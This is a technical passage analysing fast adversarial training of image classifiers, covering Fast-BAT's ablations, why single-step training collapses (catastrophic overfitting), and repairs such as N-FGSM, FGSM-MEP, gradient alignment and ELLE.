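The baselines show this gap too, at 8.9 points for 2-step PGD, 8.1 for 7-step PGD and 9.3 for Fast-AT. Fast-BAT therefore keeps its ranking against them under the stronger test, but the PGD figures overstate how robust all of the networks are. The 18.79% is only 8.79 points above the 10% that a classifier giving every image the same label would score under any attack.

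PGD can also give a misleading comparison between two versions of the same method. Zhang and colleagues tested Fast-BAT networks trained at 16/255 and 8/255 against attacks of size 8/255. The network trained at 16/255 had slightly higher accuracy under PGD (49.05% against 48.83%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (43.64% against 45.19%).

### The choice of linearisation point

The most informative ablation changes only the point z at which Fast-BAT linearises the attacker's loss. These are the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 16/255:

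| Linearisation point z | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One unsigned gradient step (default) | 68.16% | 27.69% |
| Uniformly random point, as in Fast-AT | 43.42% | 21.25% |
| Random corner of the ε-box | 62.19% | 16.5% |
| One signed step of 0.5ε | 75.30% | 19.42% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the version with a uniformly random z suffers from catastrophic overfitting. Its PGD accuracy is still well above zero, presumably because early stopping kept a checkpoint from before the collapse. That would also explain its low clean accuracy, since the network would have had little training by then.

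That version has the true gradient in the linear model and the implicit-gradient term in the weight update, the two features that the bi-level derivation adds to Fast-AT. Yet its results are within a point of Fast-AT's 44.15% and 21.83%. Without the warm-up step, these features brought no measurable benefit at this ε.

A second attack gradient is not enough either, because the version with a signed warm-up also computes two and has lower PGD accuracy than the version with a random start. The best version combined two unsigned steps with the extra term. The bi-level formulation does not predict this, because the closed-form attack and the implicit-gradient formula are equally valid for all four choices of z. Zhang and colleagues found the best choice by experiment, so the bi-level formulation alone does not explain Fast-BAT's robustness.

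### The missing run without the implicit gradient

An experiment that kept the two unsigned steps but set the implicit gradient's learning rate, α₂, to zero would measure what that gradient contributes. The paper includes no such experiment, and its test of α₂ seems to have changed the attack step as well.

Three of the four PGD accuracies in the test of α₂ also appear in the test of λ, and for two of them the settings nearly match. The usual rule for α₂ gives 0.0255α₁ when 1/λ is 1000/255 and 0.017α₁ when it is 1500/255. The α₂ test lists 0.025α₁ and 0.0167α₁ for the same two accuracies. If these are the same runs, a smaller α₂ always came with a longer attack step, and the rise in robustness could be due entirely to the stronger attack.

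The fourth value, 0.008α₁, gave 57.92% clean and 20.53% PGD accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that α₂ can be too small. These figures do not appear in the test of λ, but if λ was at its default, the coefficient of the gradient penalty fell only from 0.05 to about 0.04. That change seems unlikely to lower clean accuracy by 10 points and robust accuracy by 7. Another setting may have changed, or training may have been unstable, but the paper reports no spread for this test.

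Varying λ shows that Fast-BAT is sensitive to its attack step. Raising 1/λ from 2500/255 to 3500/255 lowered PGD accuracy from 27.69% to 25.32% and clean accuracy from 68.16% to 64.37%. Zhang and colleagues describe robust accuracy as converging in this range, but the 2.37-point drop in PGD accuracy is about 15 times the standard deviation they report for the default setting (0.16 points).

The comparison with the Hessian-aware version does not isolate the effect of the implicit-gradient term, because both versions contain it. Including the Hessian had little effect on PGD accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.35 points at both values of ε. In the same experiments, Fast-BAT's lead over Fast-AT depended on the activation function. It was 3.2 points with Softplus under PGD at ε = 16/255, and 0.7 points with Swish over three runs. Fast-AT's standard deviation with Swish was 2.2, so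 Fast-BAT may not have improved robustness there, though it did improve clean accuracy, from 52.03% to 62.59%.

### The transfer-attack check

A defence can appear robust because its gradients give an attacker poor directions, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. A transfer attack can help detect this by computing perturbations on another network and applying them to the defended one. If they do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack has missed stronger perturbations.

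Zhang and colleagues generated 20-step PGD perturbations at ε = 8/255 on three ordinarily trained networks, then tested Fast-BAT against those perturbations. Its accuracy was between 78.03% and 79.93%, compared with 48.67% under direct PGD, so it passed this transfer test.

The transfer test was easy to pass. Perturbations made for ordinary networks barely affected the Fast-BAT network, whose clean accuracy is about 80%, so a direct attack would have had to fail almost completely for the transferred one to lower accuracy more. Perturbations made on another adversarially trained network would probably have been a harder test. The AutoAttack result is better evidence because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients. At this ε, it lowered Fast-BAT's accuracy 3.6 points below the PGD-attack figure, the same drop as for 7-step PGD training. Zhang and colleagues also point to a smooth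 loss surface, but their plot covers a single image. The transfer test did not cover ε = 16/255, where Fast-AT collapses.

### Longer training and independent tests

Zhang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison without early stopping, over a range of ε. Fast-AT's PGD accuracy dropped sharply when ε exceeded 8/255, while Fast-BAT's did not. But they acknowledge that 2-step PGD with a random start also avoided this collapse, so avoiding it in this setting did not require an implicit gradient.

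Twenty epochs with a cyclic learning rate is also a mild test. Li, Wang and colleagues ran Fast-AT with 25 random seeds for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that drops in steps, in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Every run collapsed before about epoch 70. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that several later fast methods mostly delay the collapse. A 20-epoch experiment cannot show whether Fast-BAT prevents it or only delays it past the end of training.

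No independent re-test of Fast-BAT from 2023 to 2026 has come to light, though one may exist. Three papers that could naturally have included one do not. Wang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and reported both the best and the last checkpoint, which is the kind of test Fast-BAT lacks. Their method also starts from a bi-level view, but Fast-BAT is not among their baselines. Teymourian and colleagues cite Fast-BAT but do not include it among the eleven single-step methods they compare. Pan and Yao neither cite it nor include it in their benchmark.

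The benchmark does show how much the training recipe can matter. Fast-AT-GA, which Zhang and colleagues considered their strongest baseline, scored 43.24% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in the 2022 experiments, about 2 points below Fast-BAT's 45.19%. In the newer tests it scored 47.99%, but Pan and Yao used a slightly different network, trained for 100 epochs with label smoothing, and averaged the weights over training. For PGD training, weight averaging alone raised accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49%, a larger gain than Fast-BAT's over Fast-AT. Whether Fast-BAT would gain as much from the same recipe is unknown, so its score cannot be ranked against the newer ones.

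Results on CIFAR-10 may also be a poor guide to results on other kinds of images. N-FGSM, a single-step method with stronger starting noise, reached 47.77% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% for N-FGSM at the same ε and 35.54% for their own method. Fast-BAT has no published result on such data, so it is unclear which of the two methods it would resemble.

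## Why single-step training collapses

Single-step training can make a network more robust for twenty epochs and then destroy nearly all of that robustness within one more. The attack step treats the loss as linear, which helps explain the collapse. The amount of loss a single step can miss is bounded, but the bound grows as the loss surface becomes more curved, and nothing in the training objective keeps the surface close to linear.

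### How much a single step can miss

Write $L(\delta)=\ell(\theta,z)+g^{\top}(\delta-z)$ for the linear model at z. Suppose the real loss stays within γ of this model everywhere in the box, so that $|\ell(\theta,\delta)-L(\delta)|\le\gamma$ for every δ in C. The smallest such γ is the linearisation error. Let $\delta_{\mathrm{lin}}$ be the point of C that maximises L. Then for any δ in C,

$$\ell(\theta,\delta)\ \le\ L(\delta)+\gamma\ \le\ L(\delta_{\mathrm{lin}})+\gamma\ \le\ \ell(\theta,\delta_{\mathrm{lin}})+2\gamma.$$

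The middle inequality holds because $\delta_{\mathrm{lin}}$ maximises L, and the other two apply the error limit at δ and at $\delta_{\mathrm{lin}}$. The highest loss in the box is therefore at most 2γ above the loss at $\delta_{\mathrm{lin}}$. PGD clips every iterate back into C, so it cannot exceed this limit however many steps or restarts it uses.

L reaches its maximum at the FGSM corner for the gradient at z. Fast-AT's step of 1.25ε sometimes stops short of that corner, so its bound must include the predicted rise it misses. The missed rise was about 0.0025 in the earlier three-pixel example.

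The same inequality gives a lower limit on γ. If PGD reaches a higher loss than the single step, γ is at least half the difference. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on any misclassified image, so if the loss at the FGSM corner is 0.1 and PGD finds a misclassified point, γ is at least about 0.3. A network that classifies FGSM images confidently but fails against PGD must therefore have a large linearisation error. This follows from the inequality alone, but experiments can show when the error grows and why.

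*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) defined the same quantity for z = 0 and called it the local linearity measure. The paper proved that the loss changes by at most $|\delta^{\top}g|+\gamma$ anywhere in the box, so the worst loss is at most the clean loss plus ε‖g‖₁ plus γ. This bound is never looser than the 2γ bound at z = 0, but it uses the rise in loss that the linear model predicts, whereas single-step training minimises the actual loss at the corner.

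Curvature limits γ when the loss is twice differentiable. If the curvature is at most K in every direction throughout the box, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\gamma\ \le\ \frac{K}{2}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\|\delta-z\|_2^2.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with z = 0 and ε = 8/255, the squared distance is at most 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.02, so γ is at most about 1.5K. Doubling ε quadruples this bound. In a ReLU network, the slopes also jump at kinks, and these jumps add to γ even where the curvature between them is zero.

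Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 while training a wide residual network against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. At γ = 10, the bound allows PGD to add up to 20 to the loss, although guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. They estimated γ with a 50-step search, so the true values may be higher. Two steps don't always give such a distorted surface. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) successfully trained a two-step network at the same ε with a different schedule and step size.

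### A failure with one pixel

Suppose an image has a single pixel value, and the loss at perturbation t is

$$\ell(t)=0.1+2\max\!\big(0,\ \sin(\pi t/\varepsilon)\big),\qquad -\varepsilon\le t\le\varepsilon.$$

The loss is flat at 0.1 for negative t. For positive t it rises to 2.1 at t = ε/2 and falls back to 0.1 at t = ε. Suppose an attack starts at t = 0.1ε, where the loss is 0.72 and the slope is positive. A single signed step of ε overshoots the box, and clipping moves it back to t = ε, where the loss is 0.10. Two signed steps of ε/4 reach 0.35ε, where the loss is 1.88, and then 0.6ε, where it is 2.00.

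The linear model at the starting point predicts a loss of 6.10 at t = ε, so γ is about 6.0. The bound limits the loss under any attack to 0.1 + 2 × 6.0 ≈ 12.1, which is correct but too loose to be useful, since the real maximum is 2.1.

A random start does not help here. Fast-AT's step of 1.25ε moves any start on the rising side to t = ε and any start on the falling side to the flat region. Starts in the flat region don't move because the slope is zero. The single-step loss is therefore 0.1 from almost every start. This depends on the left half being exactly flat. If it sloped slightly upwards to the right, three-eighths of all starts would land on the bump, and the bump would raise the training loss.

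### Why training bends the surface

In the example the bump was already there. To see why training might create one, let the defender control a single weight b between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_b(t)=0.1+2\max\!\Big(0,\ (1-b)\,\frac{t}{\varepsilon}+b\,\sin\frac{\pi t}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

At b = 0 the loss rises in a straight line from t = 0 to t = ε, and at b = 1 it is the bump from before. The slope at t = 0.1ε is positive for every b, so the signed step of size ε always ends at t = ε, where the loss is 2.1 − 2b.

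| b | Loss after the single step | Worst loss in the box | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.65 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.86 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 6.0 |

A little bending reduces the worst loss because it lowers the loss near t = ε, where the straight line is highest. But bending also raises the loss between t = 0 and about 0.74ε, so too much creates a new peak there. The worst loss is lowest near b = 0.32, where a defender with an exact attack would stop. In single-step training, every increase in b lowers the training loss at the same rate, so training continues to b = 1, where the worst loss is as high as it was without bending.

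In the linearisation account, this feedback causes collapse. The defender can lower its training loss either by making the image harder to misclassify or by bending the loss surface so that the single step misses the peak. The linearised objective contains the real loss at only one point and no penalty on γ, so it rewards both equally. Once the step misses the peak, the weight update also lacks the information needed to lower that peak.

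Differentiating through the attack does not solve this problem. In the toy example, Fast-BAT's unsigned step from t = 0.1ε would also overshoot the box, because the slope is steep. The mask would then be zero and the implicit-gradient term would vanish, so Fast-BAT's main step would make the same weight update as FGSM training.

### What happens to the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending in real networks with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

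$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,0),\ \nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where η is a uniformly random point in the ε-box. The value is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, and it collapsed around epoch 23. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss.

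The surface also stops rising steadily along the attack direction. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes a 2021 finding by Kim, Lee and Lee that a collapsed model can withstand the full-sized perturbation but fail against a smaller one. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same reversal and suggests that new decision boundaries form around the perturbed images. Teymourian and colleagues varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. In the opposite direction, the pattern was reversed. The one-pixel bump is a simple version of this shape.

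Several measures of non-linearity change before PGD accuracy does. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM training runs, gradient alignment began to fall at about batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. Their measure, PertAlign, fell at the same time. It compares the input gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training already computes.

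Tsiligkaridis and Roberts could detect collapse from the length of a two-step Frank-Wolfe perturbation, even though that attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. If the gradients at the attack's two steps are unrelated, about half their signs differ, and the perturbation shrinks to roughly 75% of its maximum length.

The most direct evidence on the cause comes from a network small enough to inspect, a single convolutional layer with four filters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed too. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

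In this network, the filter's output on a clean image was mostly negative, so ReLU set most of it to zero. Small random noise made nearly half the outputs positive, and the gradient then ran through different parts of the image. Suppose that, out of 100 equally weighted patches, 4 are active on the clean image, 50 on the noisy one and 2 on both. The cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is then 2/√(4 × 50) ≈ 0.14. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

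### What the random start contributes

In the runs of Wong and colleagues that collapsed, the models trained only on perturbations at corners of the box, which made it plausible that intermediate perturbations prevent collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every final perturbation in ten-step PGD training to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners is harmless if the attack chooses them well.

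They argue instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, because the linear model is more accurate over shorter distances. For Fast-AT's usual step, the typical perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that step size reached 45.35% under early stopping, close to Fast-AT's 45.60%, while the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%.

The experiment is convincing, but the explanation uses the wrong distance. Fast-AT linearises at the random start z, so the relevant distance is from z to δ, not from the clean image to δ. Compared with FGSM, the random start reduces the average squared length of δ by 21%, but the average squared value of the relevant distance by only 9%. Shortening the FGSM step reduces the latter by 23%, yet shortened FGSM was no more robust than Fast-AT. Linearisation distance can explain why shorter steps help, but not why these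 two methods performed equally well.

The size of the gradient also matters. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient norm and ran Fast-AT on each group. As the step size increased, the groups with large gradients collapsed first. This fits the bound, because multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies γ by the same constant, though it leaves gradient alignment unchanged.

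### Is high alignment necessary or sufficient?

A single step can work even when gradients are poorly aligned. Suppose the loss gradient with respect to two pixels is (1, 0.1) at one point and (0.1, 1) at another. The cosine between these gradients is only about 0.2. But if both slopes stay positive throughout the box, raising both pixels to their limits is the exact worst case, and FGSM finds it. γ doesn't need to be small either, since FGSM is exact for logistic regression, whose loss is curved.

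High alignment is not sufficient either, because it is measured at random points, while the attack moves to a corner of the box. For example, suppose the loss depends on δ only through $v=s^{\top}\delta/\sqrt d$, where s is a fixed pattern of signs. The loss rises linearly up to v = 0.2, peaks at v = 0.87 and returns to its starting value at v = 1.74. On a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the FGSM corner is at v = 1.74. At random points in the box, v has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so it practically never leaves the linear part. Alignment is therefore 1 to many decimal places, but the single step does not increase the loss, while two PGD steps of 2/255 reach the peak. PertAlign would detect this failure, because the gradient has reversed at the attacked image.

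The evidence from real networks is mixed. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and 4/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decline gradually during FGSM training without collapse. They also found that penalising misalignment prevented collapse on CIFAR-10, even at ε = 32/255. But *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method collapsed in all three runs at ε = 16/255. It does not report alignment in those runs, so the penalty may have failed to keep alignment high.

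Pan describes a collapsed run that looks like a clearer counterexample. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction stayed at 0.854, although test accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 25.6%. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution, because accuracy on the validation images under ten-step PGD was still 59.2%. But the two accuracies were measured with different numbers of attack steps as well as on different images, so ten steps may have been too few to find the errors. Testing the same images with both attacks would show whether they were.

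### Weight drift

Pan followed the collapse in finer detail than the earlier studies, training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the weights and their exponential moving average, which changes more slowly because it gives most of its weight to earlier values. Three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Ten-step PGD accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5%, which looks like a single jump when measured once per epoch. A rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the main fall took only about 75 batches.

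Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With averaged weights, PGD accuracy stayed at 44% to 46%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack had been falling for 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Afterwards, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so testing with only a few PGD steps can fail to reveal the collapse.

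Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. Across twelve pairs of checkpoints, the training objective changed by no more than 7.5%. On the paths after collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training objective, so training does not reverse the drift.

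The absence of a restoring force fits the feedback account well. Pan also claims that the weights drift there because of gradient noise, without the objective favouring the move, but the evidence for this is weaker. The paths start at the averaged weights, not at the weights from just before the collapse. Averaging itself improves a network, and Pan measured a 6-point gain in clean accuracy from switching to the averaged weights. That gain could hide a fall in training loss caused by the drift.

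The training protocol also uses label smoothing, which mixes the correct label with the other classes. At Pan's setting of 0.4, the smoothed cross-entropy cannot fall below roughly 1.4, and a uniform guess gives a loss of 2.3. If the measured objective includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is at least an eighth of the range between those two values. Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average. One would expect such a bias if bending the surface lowered the training loss.

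### Abnormal adversarial examples

Other explanations focus on the training images rather than the loss surface. An abnormal adversarial example is a training image on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which training on such images further distorts the decision boundary and produces more of them. In Lin's runs at ε = 16/255, Fast-AT collapsed at epoch 9, and suppressing these images prevented the collapse.

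The linearisation account already covers abnormal examples. The linear model never predicts a fall in loss, so if the real loss falls at the corner, γ must be at least the size of the fall plus the predicted rise. The one-pixel attack, which lowers the loss from 0.72 to 0.10, is an example. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient alignment did. Abnormal examples may therefore speed up a collapse that has already begun, though one run is not enough to establish that order in general.

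### The backdoor account

Zhao and colleagues argue that collapse is a weak form of a backdoor, in which a network has learned to associate a small pattern, called a trigger, with a particular label. FGSM computes its perturbation using the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, which the network can learn to use. This would explain why accuracy on attacked images can exceed clean accuracy. The linearisation account allows the loss at the corner to fall low enough for this to happen, but it does not identify the features the network uses there.

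Zhao and colleagues' evidence for a shared trigger is less clear. In a stable network, the signed perturbations of different classes formed separate groups. After collapse, the groups overlapped completely, which is hard to reconcile with a strong trigger for each class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbations. They also found that perturbations within a class were less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a common trigger would be expected to make them more similar.

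The main test adds a term that pushes each signed perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, Fast-AT at ε = 16/255 finished with 21.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.00% without it. But the printed formula uses the sign of the gradient, whose derivative with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary backpropagation through the term would therefore have no effect, so the implementation presumably does something else, and it is unclear what the test changed.

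Zhao and colleagues also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and prevented collapse by penalising them. These weights resemble the oversized Laplace filter in the four-filter network. Pan's results suggest that collapse is less simple in deep networks, since restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most recovered only a small part of the lost robustness. Because penalties on gradients, perturbations and weights can all prevent collapse, the success of any one of them is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

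### Loss of cross-class features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they measure how much each feature contributes to the class score on attacked images, then add up the positive cosine similarities between different classes' contributions. In single-step training, this sum fell to 2.1 after collapse, which they interpret as the network forgetting almost all its shared features.

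This evidence is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, because the measurement uses attacked images and a successful attack changes the features being measured. In the paper's multi-step training at ε = 8/255, the score also fell sharply, from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, but robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. A network can therefore suffer a large loss of shared features and keep most of its robustness. The linearisation account does not predict which features a network will lose, and the loss of shared features does not explain why single-step training fails so suddenly.

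### Why collapse starts when it does

In the toy example with the weight b, training bends the surface from the first update. In real networks, this usually starts only after many epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain part of the delay by proving that a wide, randomly initialised convolutional layer has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and patches. In their deep network, alignment started at 0.85. FGSM therefore works reasonably well on the initial surface, and the weights have to move some distance before it fails.

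The bound also gives a reason to expect collapse more often at larger ε, since the same curvature produces a larger error over a longer distance. In their 30-epoch CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM training worked up to 6/255, while Fast-AT worked up to 9/255 and had zero robust accuracy at 10/255. But on ImageNet at 6/255, Fast-AT's alignment and PGD accuracy dropped after three epochs while plain FGSM stayed stable, the opposite of what perturbation length would suggest. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so this may have been chance.

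Pan found that images whose correct class had only a small lead over the next one tended to lose their robustness first, and a second training run reproduced much of the order. In the last 3,000 batches before collapse, the cosine between attack directions also fluctuated far more than before, as measurements often do in systems approaching a tipping point. This increase appeared in both seeds examined, but it does not identify what causes the collapse.

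Collapse also depends partly on chance. Before it had a safeguard, Pan's own fast method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in their random seed. Taking extra measurements during training altered the sequence of random numbers and changed which seeds collapsed. A theory based only on ε, step size and architecture therefore cannot predict the epoch in which a particular run will collapse.

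## Repairing the single-step attack

The bound on how far a single-step attack can fall short of the maximum loss grows with the curvature of the loss and with the distance over which the attack relies on a linear approximation. Some repairs penalise curvature directly, and others shorten the step when the loss stops rising along it. Stronger noise, the repair that needs the least computation, does not obviously do either, but it works well on the standard benchmarks.

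### Stronger noise without clipping

In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) changed Fast-AT in two places. Their method, N-FGSM, draws the starting point z from a wider range than the attacker may use, and it does not clip the result:

$$z_i\sim U[-k,k],\qquad \delta=z+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,z)\big).$$

The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε, so a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. The attack still needs only one gradient, and training takes about as much compute as Fast-AT.

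N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation, so the attack should start from the noisy image. Clipping around the clean image can undo the whole attack step. For example, if the noise raises a pixel 2ε above its clean value and the loss gradient there is positive, clipping brings the pixel back to ε above the clean value.

One ablation by de Jorge and colleagues removes the clipping from Fast-AT but keeps the same starting noise (k = ε) and step size (α = 1.25ε). Training with this attack gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 46.08% for Fast-AT. But when they raised the step size to 1.5ε with the same noise, robust accuracy fell to zero. Longer steps need more noise, and training with longer steps and no noise also collapsed.

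These results are hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. If the signs are independent of the noise, the average squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is 7/3 times that of an FGSM perturbation. The distance from z to δ is also no shorter than in plain FGSM. So the noise must help by changing the loss surface that training produces.

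This could happen because the two methods spread their training points differently. Where the loss rises with a pixel's value, Fast-AT puts five-eighths of that pixel's perturbations at exactly ε, while N-FGSM spreads them evenly from −ε to 3ε. In the earlier bending example, the defender gained by lowering the loss at the single point where every attack ended, but N-FGSM's attacks don't all end at one point.

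Noise also acts as a mild curvature penalty. Averaging a smooth loss over noise of half-width k adds roughly

$$\frac{k^2}{6}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\delta_i^2}$$

to it, so training lowers the curvature along with the loss. Noise of 2ε is too large for this expansion to be accurate, but the loss surfaces that de Jorge and colleagues plotted after N-FGSM training were undistorted and resembled those from gradient-alignment training.

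On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and Fast-AT reached 16.49%, while plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that plain FGSM stayed stable at this ε while Fast-AT deteriorated, so the ranking of these two methods probably depends on the seed or the training settings. At ε = 2/255, N-FGSM did no better than plain FGSM.

N-FGSM's default settings did not work in every case. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it needed k = 4ε at ε = 16/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it needed a shorter step at ε = 10/255 and 12/255. The gap between N-FGSM and ten-step PGD training also widened as ε increased.

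### Starting from earlier perturbations

FGSM-MEP, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), replaces the random start with one that it has built up over earlier epochs. For every training image it stores a starting perturbation η and a decaying sum m of past gradient signs. As Wang and colleagues restate the rule, epoch t computes

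$$s_t=\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\eta_t)\big),\qquad \delta_t=\Pi_{\mathcal C}(\eta_t+\alpha s_t),$$

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+s_t,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal C}\big(\eta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

The network trains on δ_t, and the next epoch starts from η_{t+1}. This resembles a multi-step attack that takes one step per epoch, except that the network changes between steps.

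The stored start can shorten the distance that the linear model has to cover. With α = ε, two updates in the same direction put a coordinate of η at the edge of the ε-box. Clipping keeps it there if the new gradient has the same sign, but if the sign has flipped, it moves back to zero. So if 10% of the signs flip, the squared distance from η to δ is a tenth of what it is in FGSM.

This makes the step more likely to raise the loss near its start, but does not protect against a peak on the far side of the box. The opposite corner is 2ε away in every coordinate, so the curvature bound on γ is four times as large as from a zero start.

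Wang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs at ε = 8/255. FGSM-MEP reached 48.23% accuracy under AutoAttack in 57 minutes, and ten-step PGD training reached 48.77% in 199 minutes. But on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network, FGSM-MEP collapsed in six of ten runs and Fast-AT collapsed in all ten.

FGSM-MEP also needs extra storage. Two 32-bit numbers for each colour value in 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take about 1.2 GB. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM-PGI, the family that includes FGSM-MEP, used 2.54 GB on CIFAR-10 and 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 1.39 GB and 4.56 GB for Fast-AT.

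### Penalising curvature in the defender's objective

The gradient-alignment penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion leaves the FGSM attack alone and adds a term to the upper-level loss:

$$\ell(\theta,\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})+\rho\,\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,0),\ \nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\eta)\big)\Big].$$

The cosine is the alignment measure for a single image, η is again a random point in the ε-box, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

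The penalty depends on input gradients, each of which takes a backward pass to compute. To update the weights, the algorithm must differentiate those gradients with respect to θ by backpropagating through that first pass. This double backpropagation computes products with the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell$, as Fast-BAT's gradient penalty does.

ELLE, from *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* by Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), checks linearity using only values of the loss. It draws two random points a and b in the box, picks a random point c between them, and penalises the difference between the loss at c and the value that linear interpolation predicts:

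$$\rho\,\Big[\ell(\theta,c)-(1-t)\,\ell(\theta,a)-t\,\ell(\theta,b)\Big]^2,\qquad c=(1-t)a+tb,\quad t\sim U[0,1].$$

The ELLE penalty needs three extra forward passes but no input gradient, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Unlike the cosine, it also grows when the whole loss grows, which makes it closer to the linearisation error γ.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE took about 1.5 times as long as Fast-AT on CIFAR-10, and gradient alignment took about three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, gradient alignment took 35,944 seconds, while PGD training with weight averaging took 28,573 seconds and had an AutoAttack accuracy 1.9 points higher. There is no reason to use a single-step attack if training takes that long.

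Like gradient alignment, ELLE has the weakness that it samples random points, while the attack goes to a corner. Suppose the loss has constant curvature along the attack's sign pattern and none in any other direction. The average squared distance along that pattern is 2ε²/3 between two random points. From the clean image to the corner it is dε², which is 4,608 times as much for a CIFAR-10 image. ELLE can therefore measure a nearly linear loss even when the loss bends sharply along the attack's path, unless ρ is large enough to make tiny deviations matter.

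The CIFAR-10 results suggest that ELLE failed in this way or a similar one. Its AutoAttack accuracy over three seeds averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD averaged 47.19%, with a standard deviation of 8.82 points, which would fit two runs near 52% and one near 37%. If the same run was lowest under both attacks, PGD missed about a third of the errors that AutoAttack found in that run.

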